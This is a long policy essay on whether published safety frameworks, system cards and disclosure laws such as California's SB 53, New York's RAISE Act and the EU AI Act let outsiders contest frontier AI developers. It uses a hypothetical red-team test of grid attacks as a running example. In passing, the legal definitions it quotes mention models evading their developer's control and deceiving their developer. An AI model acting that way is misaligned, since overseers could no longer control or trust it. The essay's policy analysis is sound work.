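# Whether Mandated Transparency Lets Outsiders Contest Frontier AI Developers

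## What an outsider needs in order to contest a developer

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. California's law defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frontier developers also hold nearly all the evidence about how dangerous their models are. They choose the tests, run them, keep the logs and decide whether a result is good enough to release a model. An outsider who suspects that a developer has taken a risk with other people's safety therefore starts with very little evidence.

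To contest a developer, an outsider needs a specific objection, evidence to support it, and someone to take it to who can act on it. An outsider here means anyone with no right to see the developer's internal records, such as a citizen, a journalist, an independent researcher or a campaign group. Since 2025, laws in California, the European Union and other places have required developers to write down their safety practices and, especially in California, to publish them. It is not obvious how much this helps, because an outsider may learn a good deal from the published documents and still be unable to contest anything.

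Most of the argument concerns two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. In it the developer sets thresholds of capability (a model good enough to help a novice build a biological weapon, for instance), commits to running evaluations that show whether a model has crossed one, and states what it will do if one has. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all have much the same structure, as Zhu explained in *Silent Revision* (2026). Twelve developers published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the tests the developer ran on it, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. An objection will often start with somebody comparing a system card with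 the framework to check whether the developer did what it promised.

### Five things an objection needs

In a hypothetical case, a company promises in its framework that before it releases any model, outside specialists will have two weeks to try to get the model to break into a power grid's control systems. If more than one attempt in ten succeeds, the company will hold the model back. It later releases a new model and reports in the system card that the model passed. A researcher at a small campaign group suspects that something went wrong with the test. For her objection to count, she needs a known commitment, knowledge of what the company did, a way to check it, knowledge of what information is missing and why, and a body that can act on her objection.

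The researcher can't show that the company broke a commitment without knowing what the commitment was. If the company had written only that it would test "appropriately", two days of testing would keep the promise as well as two weeks. If it had written "two weeks" but changed the words to "a suitable period" a month before the release without telling anyone, the researcher would read the current text and find no violation. Zhu's study of framework revisions starts from the problem that nobody can hold a developer to a standard that it can rewrite unnoticed.

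Suppose instead that the commitment stands, but the system card contains little more than the word "passed". The researcher does not know how long the specialists worked, how many attempts they made, or whether they tested the released model or an earlier version. She can ask, but the company does not have to answer, and asking does not by itself contest the result.

A fuller card reports fourteen days of testing and nine successes in 200 attempts, comfortably under the limit, but she cannot tell from it whether the company kept its promise or made the numbers up. She cannot rerun the test, because the public version of the model has filters that the company switched off for the specialists, and because she has no replica of a power grid. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers the models that companies use internally, acknowledges that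 without access to those models and the systems around them, it is hard to confirm a report beyond what the developer chooses to disclose. More pages from the company would not help her much. She would learn more from the raw logs, an auditor who had seen them, or one of the specialists with permission to talk.

An outsider also needs to know when the card leaves something out, and why. Suppose the specialists made 400 attempts, but the card includes only 200, all from the first week, before they had learned the model's weak points. If the company discloses the omission and gives a reason ("we have removed later results because they would help attackers"), the researcher can accept the reason, dispute it, or ask a regulator to read the missing pages. If the company doesn't disclose it, she will mistake the 200 attempts for the whole test.

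Finally, an outsider may need a regulator or court with the power to act on her evidence. Suppose she has the company's promise, the full logs, and proof that the second week went badly, and she publishes all of it. If no regulator or court has power over the matter, the company can reply that it disagrees and keep selling the model. Customers, investors and newspapers may still punish the company, and sometimes that will be enough, but a company with a popular product can often withstand a week of bad press.

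These needs can partly substitute for one another. If a regulator can demand the logs, the researcher doesn't have to check the numbers herself, provided she knows enough to persuade the regulator to look. How much an outsider must show before anyone will open the records may therefore matter more than how much the company publishes. An objection can also be effective even if it turns out to be wrong. If the company did run the full test and reported all of it, the regulator's check of the logs would clear its name, which an exchange of press statements would not.

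### Power, trust and understanding

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a modern version of the old idea that people should be able to challenge those who have power over them. He works in the republican tradition, which understands freedom as independence from arbitrary power. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) gives the people of a democracy two roles. As authors, they act together through elections to search out policies the government might pursue. As editors, they act singly or in groups to review what the government has done and challenge whatever serves only a faction. The second role guards against a majority that overrides everyone else and against insiders who can hide what goes on "in the corridors of power". In Pettit's account, the editors' strength comes from their ability to "trigger an impartial, effective adjudication".

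Pettit distinguishes three kinds of control an editor can have over a writer: the editor intervenes, the writer self-censors in advance, or the editor could intervene but chooses not to. Similarly, the invented company might run the full two weeks because it expects a good objection to succeed, even if nobody ever makes one. This makes real records hard to interpret. A year without complaints could mean that developers behave well because they fear complaints, or that outsiders have found complaining useless. Editors also save themselves work by issuing guidelines beforehand, and a disclosure law is a guideline of this sort because it settles in advance what developers must disclose.

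Pettit was writing about governments, and applying his ideas to companies needs an argument, because a developer can't make people obey it and anyone who dislikes its product can decline to buy it. One argument is that republicans worry about private power too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism describes it as a second danger alongside the despotic state, and its examples include exploitative employers and the old legal powers of husbands over wives. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the worry to multinational technology companies, on the ground that power can make people unfree even when nobody exercises it. Another argument is that declining to buy a model doesn't protect people from what others do with it. If a model helps someone black out a city, many of the people who lose electricity will never have used it.

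Republicans want institutions to meet conditions close to those on the researcher's list. In the encyclopedia's summary of Pettit's earlier work, decision-makers must give reasons that the public can debate, everyone must have an equal chance to object, and there must be forums something like courts of appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies these conditions to AI and adds requirements for access. The company should not decide whether a review takes place, reviewers need a non-waivable right to see the record, and there must be a visible path from a decision to a remedy. However, the paper's practical test is whether a person affected by an AI-assisted decision can see how to challenge it and get an impartial second look. That test suits a refused loan better than the release of a frontier model, because a release is a single decision that affects everybody and no individual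 receives a notice they can appeal.

In her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill discussed British hospitals, schools and universities that published more about themselves every year, yet by most reports the public trusted them less. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, explains that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it. A flood of information that they cannot check does not help them do this. Openness removes secrecy, but it can leave in place the deception that damages trust. Publication may even make an account less honest, since people who know that the world will read their words "may massage the truth", as in the bland references that head teachers and employers write. O'Neill prefers a form of accountability in which people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence" receive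 the account and give an independent judgement.

A long system card full of scores could therefore leave the researcher no better placed than a short one. *Transparent to whom (2018)* similarly concludes that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. But O'Neill's views also complicate the case for disclosure laws. She thought that detailed, standardised reporting often damaged the work it was meant to improve, because professionals chased whatever was easy to measure, and she wanted to leave institutions some room to govern themselves. A developer could quote her to oppose a regulator's template, but could not easily quote her to justify assessing its own work.

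Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* challenges the assumption, which O'Neill mostly leaves alone, that seeing inside a system means understanding it and being able to govern it. Several of its ten limits of transparency apply directly to the power-grid test. Exposure changes the behaviour only of those it can hurt, and Ananny and Crawford cite data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for openness. An organisation ordered to open its records can release so much that the important page gets lost among the rest. Even a complete record describes a system at one moment, so it is of limited use once the system has changed.

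In one case, image-recognition software failed on the faces of people with dark skin, and its engineers could not say exactly where the fault lay despite having full access to the design. This limits what any disclosure law can do for an outsider, because a model's developers do not know some of what she wants to know about it. She could still learn what tests they ran and how much confidence was justified, which is enough for many objections.

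### Four answers

Legislators, researchers and companies give roughly four answers to the question of whether published documents let outsiders contest a developer. The answers overlap, and a sensible person could hold two or three at once, but they lead to different expectations.

The most hopeful view is that publication is enough, because it makes promises enforceable. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks some embarrassment, while a rival that keeps the same promise pays for tests that the first company skips. On this view, once the law requires every large developer to publish its promises and penalizes breaking them, an outsider only has to compare what a developer promised with what it did and report any breach to the authorities. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, came close to this view in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill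 Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He presented the bill as codifying commitments that developers had already made, to level the playing field and increase accountability. Wiener did not claim that publication was enough by itself, and the bill also provided for incident reports and protected whistleblowers.

If this view is right, we should see complaints that quote developers' own commitments, authorities that act on those complaints, and companies that change their conduct in response. A weakness of this view is that developers write the commitments themselves. Pettit quotes the eighteenth-century radical John Trenchard, for whom people are slaves where "their magistrates choose their own Rules". A law that punishes broken promises also gives a company a reason to promise less. If frameworks grow vaguer after they become binding, that would be evidence against the hopeful answer.

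Others see publication as a first step that needs to be backed by verification. Their slogan, "trust but verify", comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a working group of experts delivered in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened the group the previous September, after vetoing an earlier AI bill of Wiener's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave people exposed if they wait. Lawmakers should therefore trust companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Lawmakers can then use the disclosures to write better laws. The report calls SB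 53 "a critical first step" and says California still needs to strengthen its means of evaluation and assessment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further, calling for third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". It predicts that people will become less willing to tolerate assurance based only on public material as AI systems grow more capable.

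The verifier is a government body or an auditor. Citizens can notice a problem and raise the alarm, which is a smaller role than that of Pettit's editor but still a real one if somebody responds. It also matters who the verifiers are. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California working group and helped write the Carnegie report, has since moved to Anthropic, and another of the Carnegie authors has moved to the California office that handles emergencies. These moves are not evidence of bias in either document, but they suggest that the pool of qualified people is small. If "trust but verify" is the right description, outsiders should often spot something suspicious but be unable to investigate further, and disputes should progress only when a regulator or an invited reviewer opens the records.

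A more pessimistic view is that disclosure can mislead, because it makes developers look accountable and so reduces the pressure on them. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about laws that require developers to describe their training data. They identify three gaps. First, the disclosures these laws require fall short of the laws' aims. A notice that the data include personal information, for example, does not let people find out whether the company used theirs. Second, the requirements are hard to enforce, since nobody can discover by questioning a chatbot whether its maker obtained consent for the data. Shen and colleagues think that the push to check such statements may have to come from people who already know they are false, such as the workers who prepared the data. Third, the information may not change what companies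 do or what the public understands. At worst, disclosure creates an illusion of substantive change, for which they borrow the term "transparency-washing".

Their evidence concerns training data, and safety tests may be somewhat easier to probe because outsiders can at least try things on a released model. They also want to repair disclosure laws rather than abolish them. Still, their argument applies to safety testing well enough to support the prediction that the documents will become longer and more uniform while developers' conduct stays the same.

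People who hold this view and people who favour "trust but verify" agree on most of the facts but disagree about what publication leads to. It may give regulators and auditors a starting point, or it may lead legislators to think they have done enough. One sign is whether a developer responds to a specific objection with evidence or by pointing out that it has published everything the law requires.

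The remaining answer is that fuller disclosure would do harm. A system card that explained exactly how the specialists got into the power grid would show the next intruder how to do it. This security worry is much older than AI. Ananny and Crawford cite Leonardo da Vinci, who kept back the details of his submarine designs for fear that men would use them for "assassinations at the bottom of the sea". Disclosure could also harm developers commercially, because their methods are worth a great deal only while rivals do not have them. Wiener promised from the start, in his press release, that companies would publish in redacted form to protect intellectual property.

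The two grounds deserve different treatment. An outsider has some interest in keeping a method of attack secret, since she might be among its victims. She has much less interest in protecting one company from another, although a firm that expects to lose its secrets may write less down or let fewer people in. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work. A third unnamed person,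 with knowledge of past dealings, said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

If the case for withholding is sound, redactions should be narrow, each should come with a stated reason, and readers should be able to judge the risk without the missing passages. The overlap that Reuters reports makes it doubtful that readers can do this, even when a company acts in good faith, because the same paragraph can be both a trade secret and the main reason for thinking a model safe. An outsider with only the redacted version cannot tell how often that happens and has to rely on someone who has read both versions.

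## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An outsider who wants to contest a developer in California will usually start with the documents the law requires the company to publish. How far she gets depends on details of the law's wording, such as whether the company must publish a risk assessment or only a summary of one.

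The law places light duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on large frontier developers. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold of 10^26 operations, and computation used for later fine-tuning counts towards that threshold. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

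Nearly all the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives a million people slightly bad medical advice falls outside the definition, whatever the total harm. SB 53 offers very little to an outsider worried about discrimination or the effect of chatbots on children.

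### The duties one by one

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, the response to incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Because the developer must "comply with" its framework, a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty, and the developer can be fined for breaking it.

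But the law fixes only the topics and leaves the content to the company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final votes, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer has to describe how it "approaches" outside assessment, and a sentence promising to consider it case by case would seem to be enough. The company in the power-grid example would have obeyed the law whether it promised two weeks of attacks or only "appropriate" testing. A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

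Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. None of that would help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet the requirement by including this information in a system card.

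The report's timing and scope make it less useful to outsiders who want to object. A developer may publish the report when it releases the model, so the law gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. The duty also applies only when a developer makes a model available for third parties to use, so a model used only by the company's own staff needs no public report, even if it is the company's most capable.

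For models in internal use, a large developer must instead send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. These are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The public never sees them. This is a serious gap because companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out. The duty also covers "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, though it would have to reconcile that with anything its framework promised about internal use.

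Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which are broadly events in which a model has caused serious harm or has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A frontier developer must tell the Office within 15 days of discovering an incident. If it learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but the Office is only required to review those from developers.

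An outsider can't obtain these incident reports through a public-records request. The act, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), exempts them from the California Public Records Act, along with the internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the attorney general. In the act's last section, the Legislature explains that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The attorney general and the Office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the act doesn't list the public as a recipient.

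Outsiders should eventually get a yearly digest. From 1 January 2027 the Office must produce a report on the incidents it has reviewed, with "anonymized and aggregated information", and send it to the Legislature and the Governor. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act does not separately require the Office to put the digest on a website, but the records exemption does not cover it, and the Assembly committee expected the summaries to be public. A reader might learn, for example, that the Office reviewed six incidents and that four involved internal use, but not which companies had them. Because there are so few large developers, the Office may have to keep the figures very coarse to stop people guessing. The digest would not include reports from the public that the Office decided not to review.

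Even this digest could leave out some incidents. The Office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to California's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. A developer could then comply by following the federal rule, which might not require it to report anything to California.

The remaining duty is a ban on statements that are "materially false or misleading". It covers what any frontier developer says about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk, and what a large developer says about its compliance with its framework. The ban applies beyond the required documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview can violate it. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a company's staff sincerely believed a claim that no competent engineer would have believed, the exemption should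 not protect the company.

The ban on misleading statements is probably more useful to an outsider than the ban on false ones. If the power-grid company ran 400 attacks and reported only the 200 from the easy first week, its system card could mislead even if every number in it were accurate. But the company would answer that it had acted in good faith, and the evidence of what its staff knew would be in its internal emails.

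The table sorts the items by who has a right to see them under SB 53.

| Who sees it | Item | Timing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework (large developers) | On the company's website; yearly review |
| Public | Changed framework and its justification (large developers) | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Public | Basic transparency report (all frontier developers) | By the time of release |
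| Public | Summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluators' involvement and other framework steps (large developers) | By the time of release |
| Public | Description of and reason for each redaction | As far as the reason for secrecy allows |
| Public | State's yearly digests of incidents and employees' reports | From 1 January 2027; anonymous and aggregated |
| State only | Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
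| State only | Developers' incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger to life |
| State only | Incident reports from members of the public | At any time; review optional |
| State only | Employees' reports to the attorney general | At any time |
| Nobody outside the company | Redacted passages | Company must keep them for five years |
| Nobody outside the company | Full risk assessments behind the summaries | No duty to hand them over |
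| Nobody outside the company | Test logs and raw results | No general duty to keep them or hand them over |
| Nobody outside the company | Incidents that fall short of the legal definition | No duty to report them |
| Nobody outside the company | Warnings that staff make through the company's internal channel | Officers and directors see them each quarter |

A company can still show the items at the bottom to reviewers it invites, and the attorney general might obtain them in a lawsuit. But the law gives outsiders no routine right to see them, and they include most of what the researcher in the power-grid example would need to check a result.

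### How redaction works

Suppose the power-grid company has written a full account of its specialists' two weeks of attacks, and its lawyers want to remove three pages before publication. The law allows this only to protect the company's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another federal or state law. The company cannot remove the pages merely because they are embarrassing or because it fears being sued.

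The redaction must also be "necessary" for that purpose, which is a fairly strict requirement. If the company could protect its method by deleting two sentences, it should not delete three pages. But the law doesn't require anyone to weigh the secret against the public's interest in it, so the company may remove a paragraph that is a genuine trade secret even if it is also the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

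The company then has to describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This qualification makes sense in some cases. For example, a note explaining that the missing pages cover a flaw in a particular brand of grid controller would itself help an attacker. But the company decides how much the note can safely reveal, and in an extreme case it could argue that any note would do harm.

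Finally, the company must keep the unredacted information for five years. This matters for later disputes because the company would break the law if it blacked out a bad result and then destroyed the original within that period.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check whether a company's redactions are justified. The company doesn't file the full text with the state, no official approves the deletions, and readers have no procedure for challenging them. The attorney general could perhaps argue in court that a document with unnecessary redactions is not a "compliant document", which would make the company liable to a fine. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect the redactions and then a way to get the missing text. SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, though SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

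The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected even to making developers justify redactions. They told the Assembly committee that this was "less effective" than exempting confidential material from disclosure altogether. Their concern about leaks was reasonable, but a note that pages are missing reveals much less than the pages themselves. Under their proposal, developers could have left those pages out without readers knowing.

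The note is useful for what a reader can infer from it. Suppose the system card has a gap where the second week should be, and the company explains that it removed "results of attacks on simulated grid controllers" to protect public safety. The researcher now knows that the second week happened and produced results. She knows the company's reason for the redaction and can ask other specialists whether it is plausible. She also knows that the pages should still exist, and until when. She can't tell whether the results were good or bad, because a sensible company would hide a successful attack and might also hide the details of a failed one. But she can now ask the attorney general about three particular pages, which is far better than asking for a general investigation.

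She learns much less from an omission without a note. From the card alone, she can't tell whether the specialists left after a week, whether they stayed and the company left the second week out of its summary, or whether the company removed the results and decided that even a note would be dangerous.

She can do better if the framework promised two weeks. A large developer's report must summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework and their results. If the framework calls for a test and the card doesn't mention it, either the company skipped the test or the report is incomplete, and both would be violations. The exception is a lawful redaction so sensitive that the company could not even describe it. An omission is therefore evidence only when an earlier promise was specific enough, so developers with vague frameworks can leave out a great deal before anyone notices.

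A larger weakness of the redaction rules is that they apply only when a company removes information from a document, and the law requires only summaries in the first place. A developer that writes "the model passed our tests of attacks on infrastructure" has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to describe or justify what it left out, and the five-year rule doesn't cover those details. A developer that wants to avoid suspicion would therefore do better to write a short report than to black out parts of a long one, and readers who treat heavy redaction as a bad sign may be punishing the companies that wrote the most.

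### Who can enforce the law

Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines in SB 53. A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a long-running breach might lead to more than $1 million in fines. Even so, bad publicity would probably deter a company of this size more than the fine would.

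The section on fines applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic transparency report, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and report incidents, but the section sets no penalty for failing to do so. The section also doesn't provide for court orders that would make a company restore a redacted page, correct a false statement or withdraw a model. SB 1047 would have allowed the attorney general to seek such orders.

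A citizen has no right to sue under these provisions. She can compare a framework with a system card and publish what she finds, or write to the company through the contact channel it must provide, although it has no duty to reply. She can report a suspected critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The act sets up no complaints procedure for anything else, such as a broken promise in a framework, so she would have to write to the attorney general as she might about any other business. She has no right to a decision or to reasons, and no appeal if nothing happens.

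Her city council can't help much either, because the act overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. She keeps whatever rights she has under other laws. Someone whom a model has injured can still sue, but only after the harm has happened.

This falls well short of Pettit's view that editors should be able to trigger an impartial judgement. A citizen can ask for one, but a single elected official decides whether it takes place. One argument for the arrangement is that it spares developers hundreds of private suits over the wording of a system card, which might lead them to write less. Another is that it keeps the interpretation of a new law in one office. It would work better for outsiders if that office had to respond to them.

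Enforcement of SB 53 depends on outsiders more than the law's text suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", leaving enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The act's text supports this objection, since it provides for no inspections. Somebody therefore has to notice a breach, and outsiders have only the published documents to work with.

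### What the amendments removed

SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. His first, SB 1047, would have created a state board for frontier models, required developers to hire independent auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it "could give the public a false sense of security". Critics of disclosure laws now similarly complain that publication could falsely reassure the public.

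SB 53 replaced most of those controls with disclosure, and amendments in the Legislature then narrowed it further. The Assembly committee listed the changes and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The following changes affect outsiders most.

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
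| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned, except if made in good faith and reasonable |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader categories | Some categories only where harm has resulted |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In the letter to the Assembly committee, the same business groups complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty, but the final act does not include this grace period. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without a legal standard, developers of more powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

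For outsiders, the loss of the audits and of public reporting on internal use probably matters more than the smaller fine. Even a $10 million fine would be small for the biggest developers. An auditor could have checked numbers that readers must take on trust, and disclosures about internal use would have covered models that the public now learns about only when something goes wrong, if at all. The good-faith exception is easier to defend because research on model safety is uncertain, and a company that feared a fine for every honest mistake might stop making specific claims that could turn out to be wrong.

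Defenders of the law also argue more broadly that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If California had fixed a list of tests in 2025, developers might still be running those tests after the models had outgrown them. Under SB 53, a company can replace a useless test as long as it publishes and explains the change. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, similarly present the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

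*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a historical reason for wanting such evidence. In a passage that the Assembly committee quoted, it cites the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. The report argues that policymakers and outside experts should learn early what AI developers know about their own products.

This is a good argument for making companies disclose, but it doesn't settle who should receive the disclosures. SB 53 sends some of the most revealing material, on incidents and internal use, to state officials confidentially. Officials can learn from it and write better laws, which is what the evidence argument depends on, but outsiders learn little that they could use to object. Critics also have a fair point about the quality of the disclosures. The Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in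 the act's opening findings, yet the act prescribes no common format or method, so two companies can describe similar tests too differently for anyone to compare them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who broadly defend the approach, treat how detailed frameworks should be as a question California still has to answer.

Defenders of SB 53 hoped that a narrow law would lead to stronger ones, and California has since taken further steps. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, on bodies that verify AI systems and a registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In November his office's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. These steps count against the fear that a disclosure law would persuade politicians they had done enough.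 They are weaker support for the claim that evidence from disclosure would lead to stronger laws, since the first yearly digest of incidents is not due until 2027. Legislators may have seen individual reports before then, but public events could just as well have moved them to act.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 but left some differences (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law adds independent audits, and New York's creates an oversight office (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

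The three laws have similar publication requirements. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), they require developers to publish information about their safety protocols, including risk assessments. Outsiders in Chicago, New York and Los Angeles will therefore read much the same kind of document, and probably the same one, since a framework on a company's website is available everywhere. The main benefit of having three laws is that a company would still have to publish if one state repealed its law.

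There is also reason to expect little difference on redaction. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, an update from a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms as nearly identical. If that holds for redaction, a developer can publish the same redacted version in all three states. A reader would then learn nothing more by comparing the states' versions, unless officials in one state were more willing than those in the others to question a redaction.

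The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it before Hochul's amendments, gave developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. A shorter deadline helps officials respond while an incident is still going on, but it can also produce poorer reports, because three days may not be enough for a company to understand what happened. The deadline matters less to outsiders than who can read the reports, which go to the government in all three states.

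Narayan has proposed that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, a step that would need no new legislation. Officials in a state with no frontier law could then see reports that a developer had filed in New York. They might spot a pattern that one office had missed, or find grounds for their own investigation. Journalists and campaign groups would still depend on officials to tell them what the reports contained.

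## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union also requires developers to document how they test their models and manage the risks, but most of this documentation goes to a regulator. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", have extra duties. The public has a right to only one document, a summary of the training data.

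### Who receives what

Article 53 covers every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the company must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The company has to provide this documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The Commission can also prescribe measurement methods to make parts of the documentation "comparable and verifiable". SB 53 has no similar provision, though in the EU only officials can compare the documentation.

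Companies that build products on the model receive a different set of documents, which must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, though the developer may withhold trade secrets. A firm selling a legal assistant built on someone else's model could therefore learn of weaknesses that its customers never hear about. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must normally supply these documents within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code recommends publishing them but does not require it.

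The developer must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect owners' refusals to let others mine their work for data. Article 53 doesn't require the developer to publish this policy, but it does require a public, "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. Developers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

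For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four more duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce risks across the EU, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. It includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it can cover harms such as discrimination.

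But Article 55 doesn't require the developer to publish anything. If the company in the power-grid example sold its model in Europe, the AI Office could demand the results of all 400 attacks, and the researcher would have no right to see any of them.

### The Code of Practice and its condition for publishing

The Act states each of these duties in a few lines. Independent experts drafted the details in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and companies that sign the Code can use it to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models write two documents, a framework and a model report, which correspond roughly to the safety frameworks and system cards that companies publish in California.

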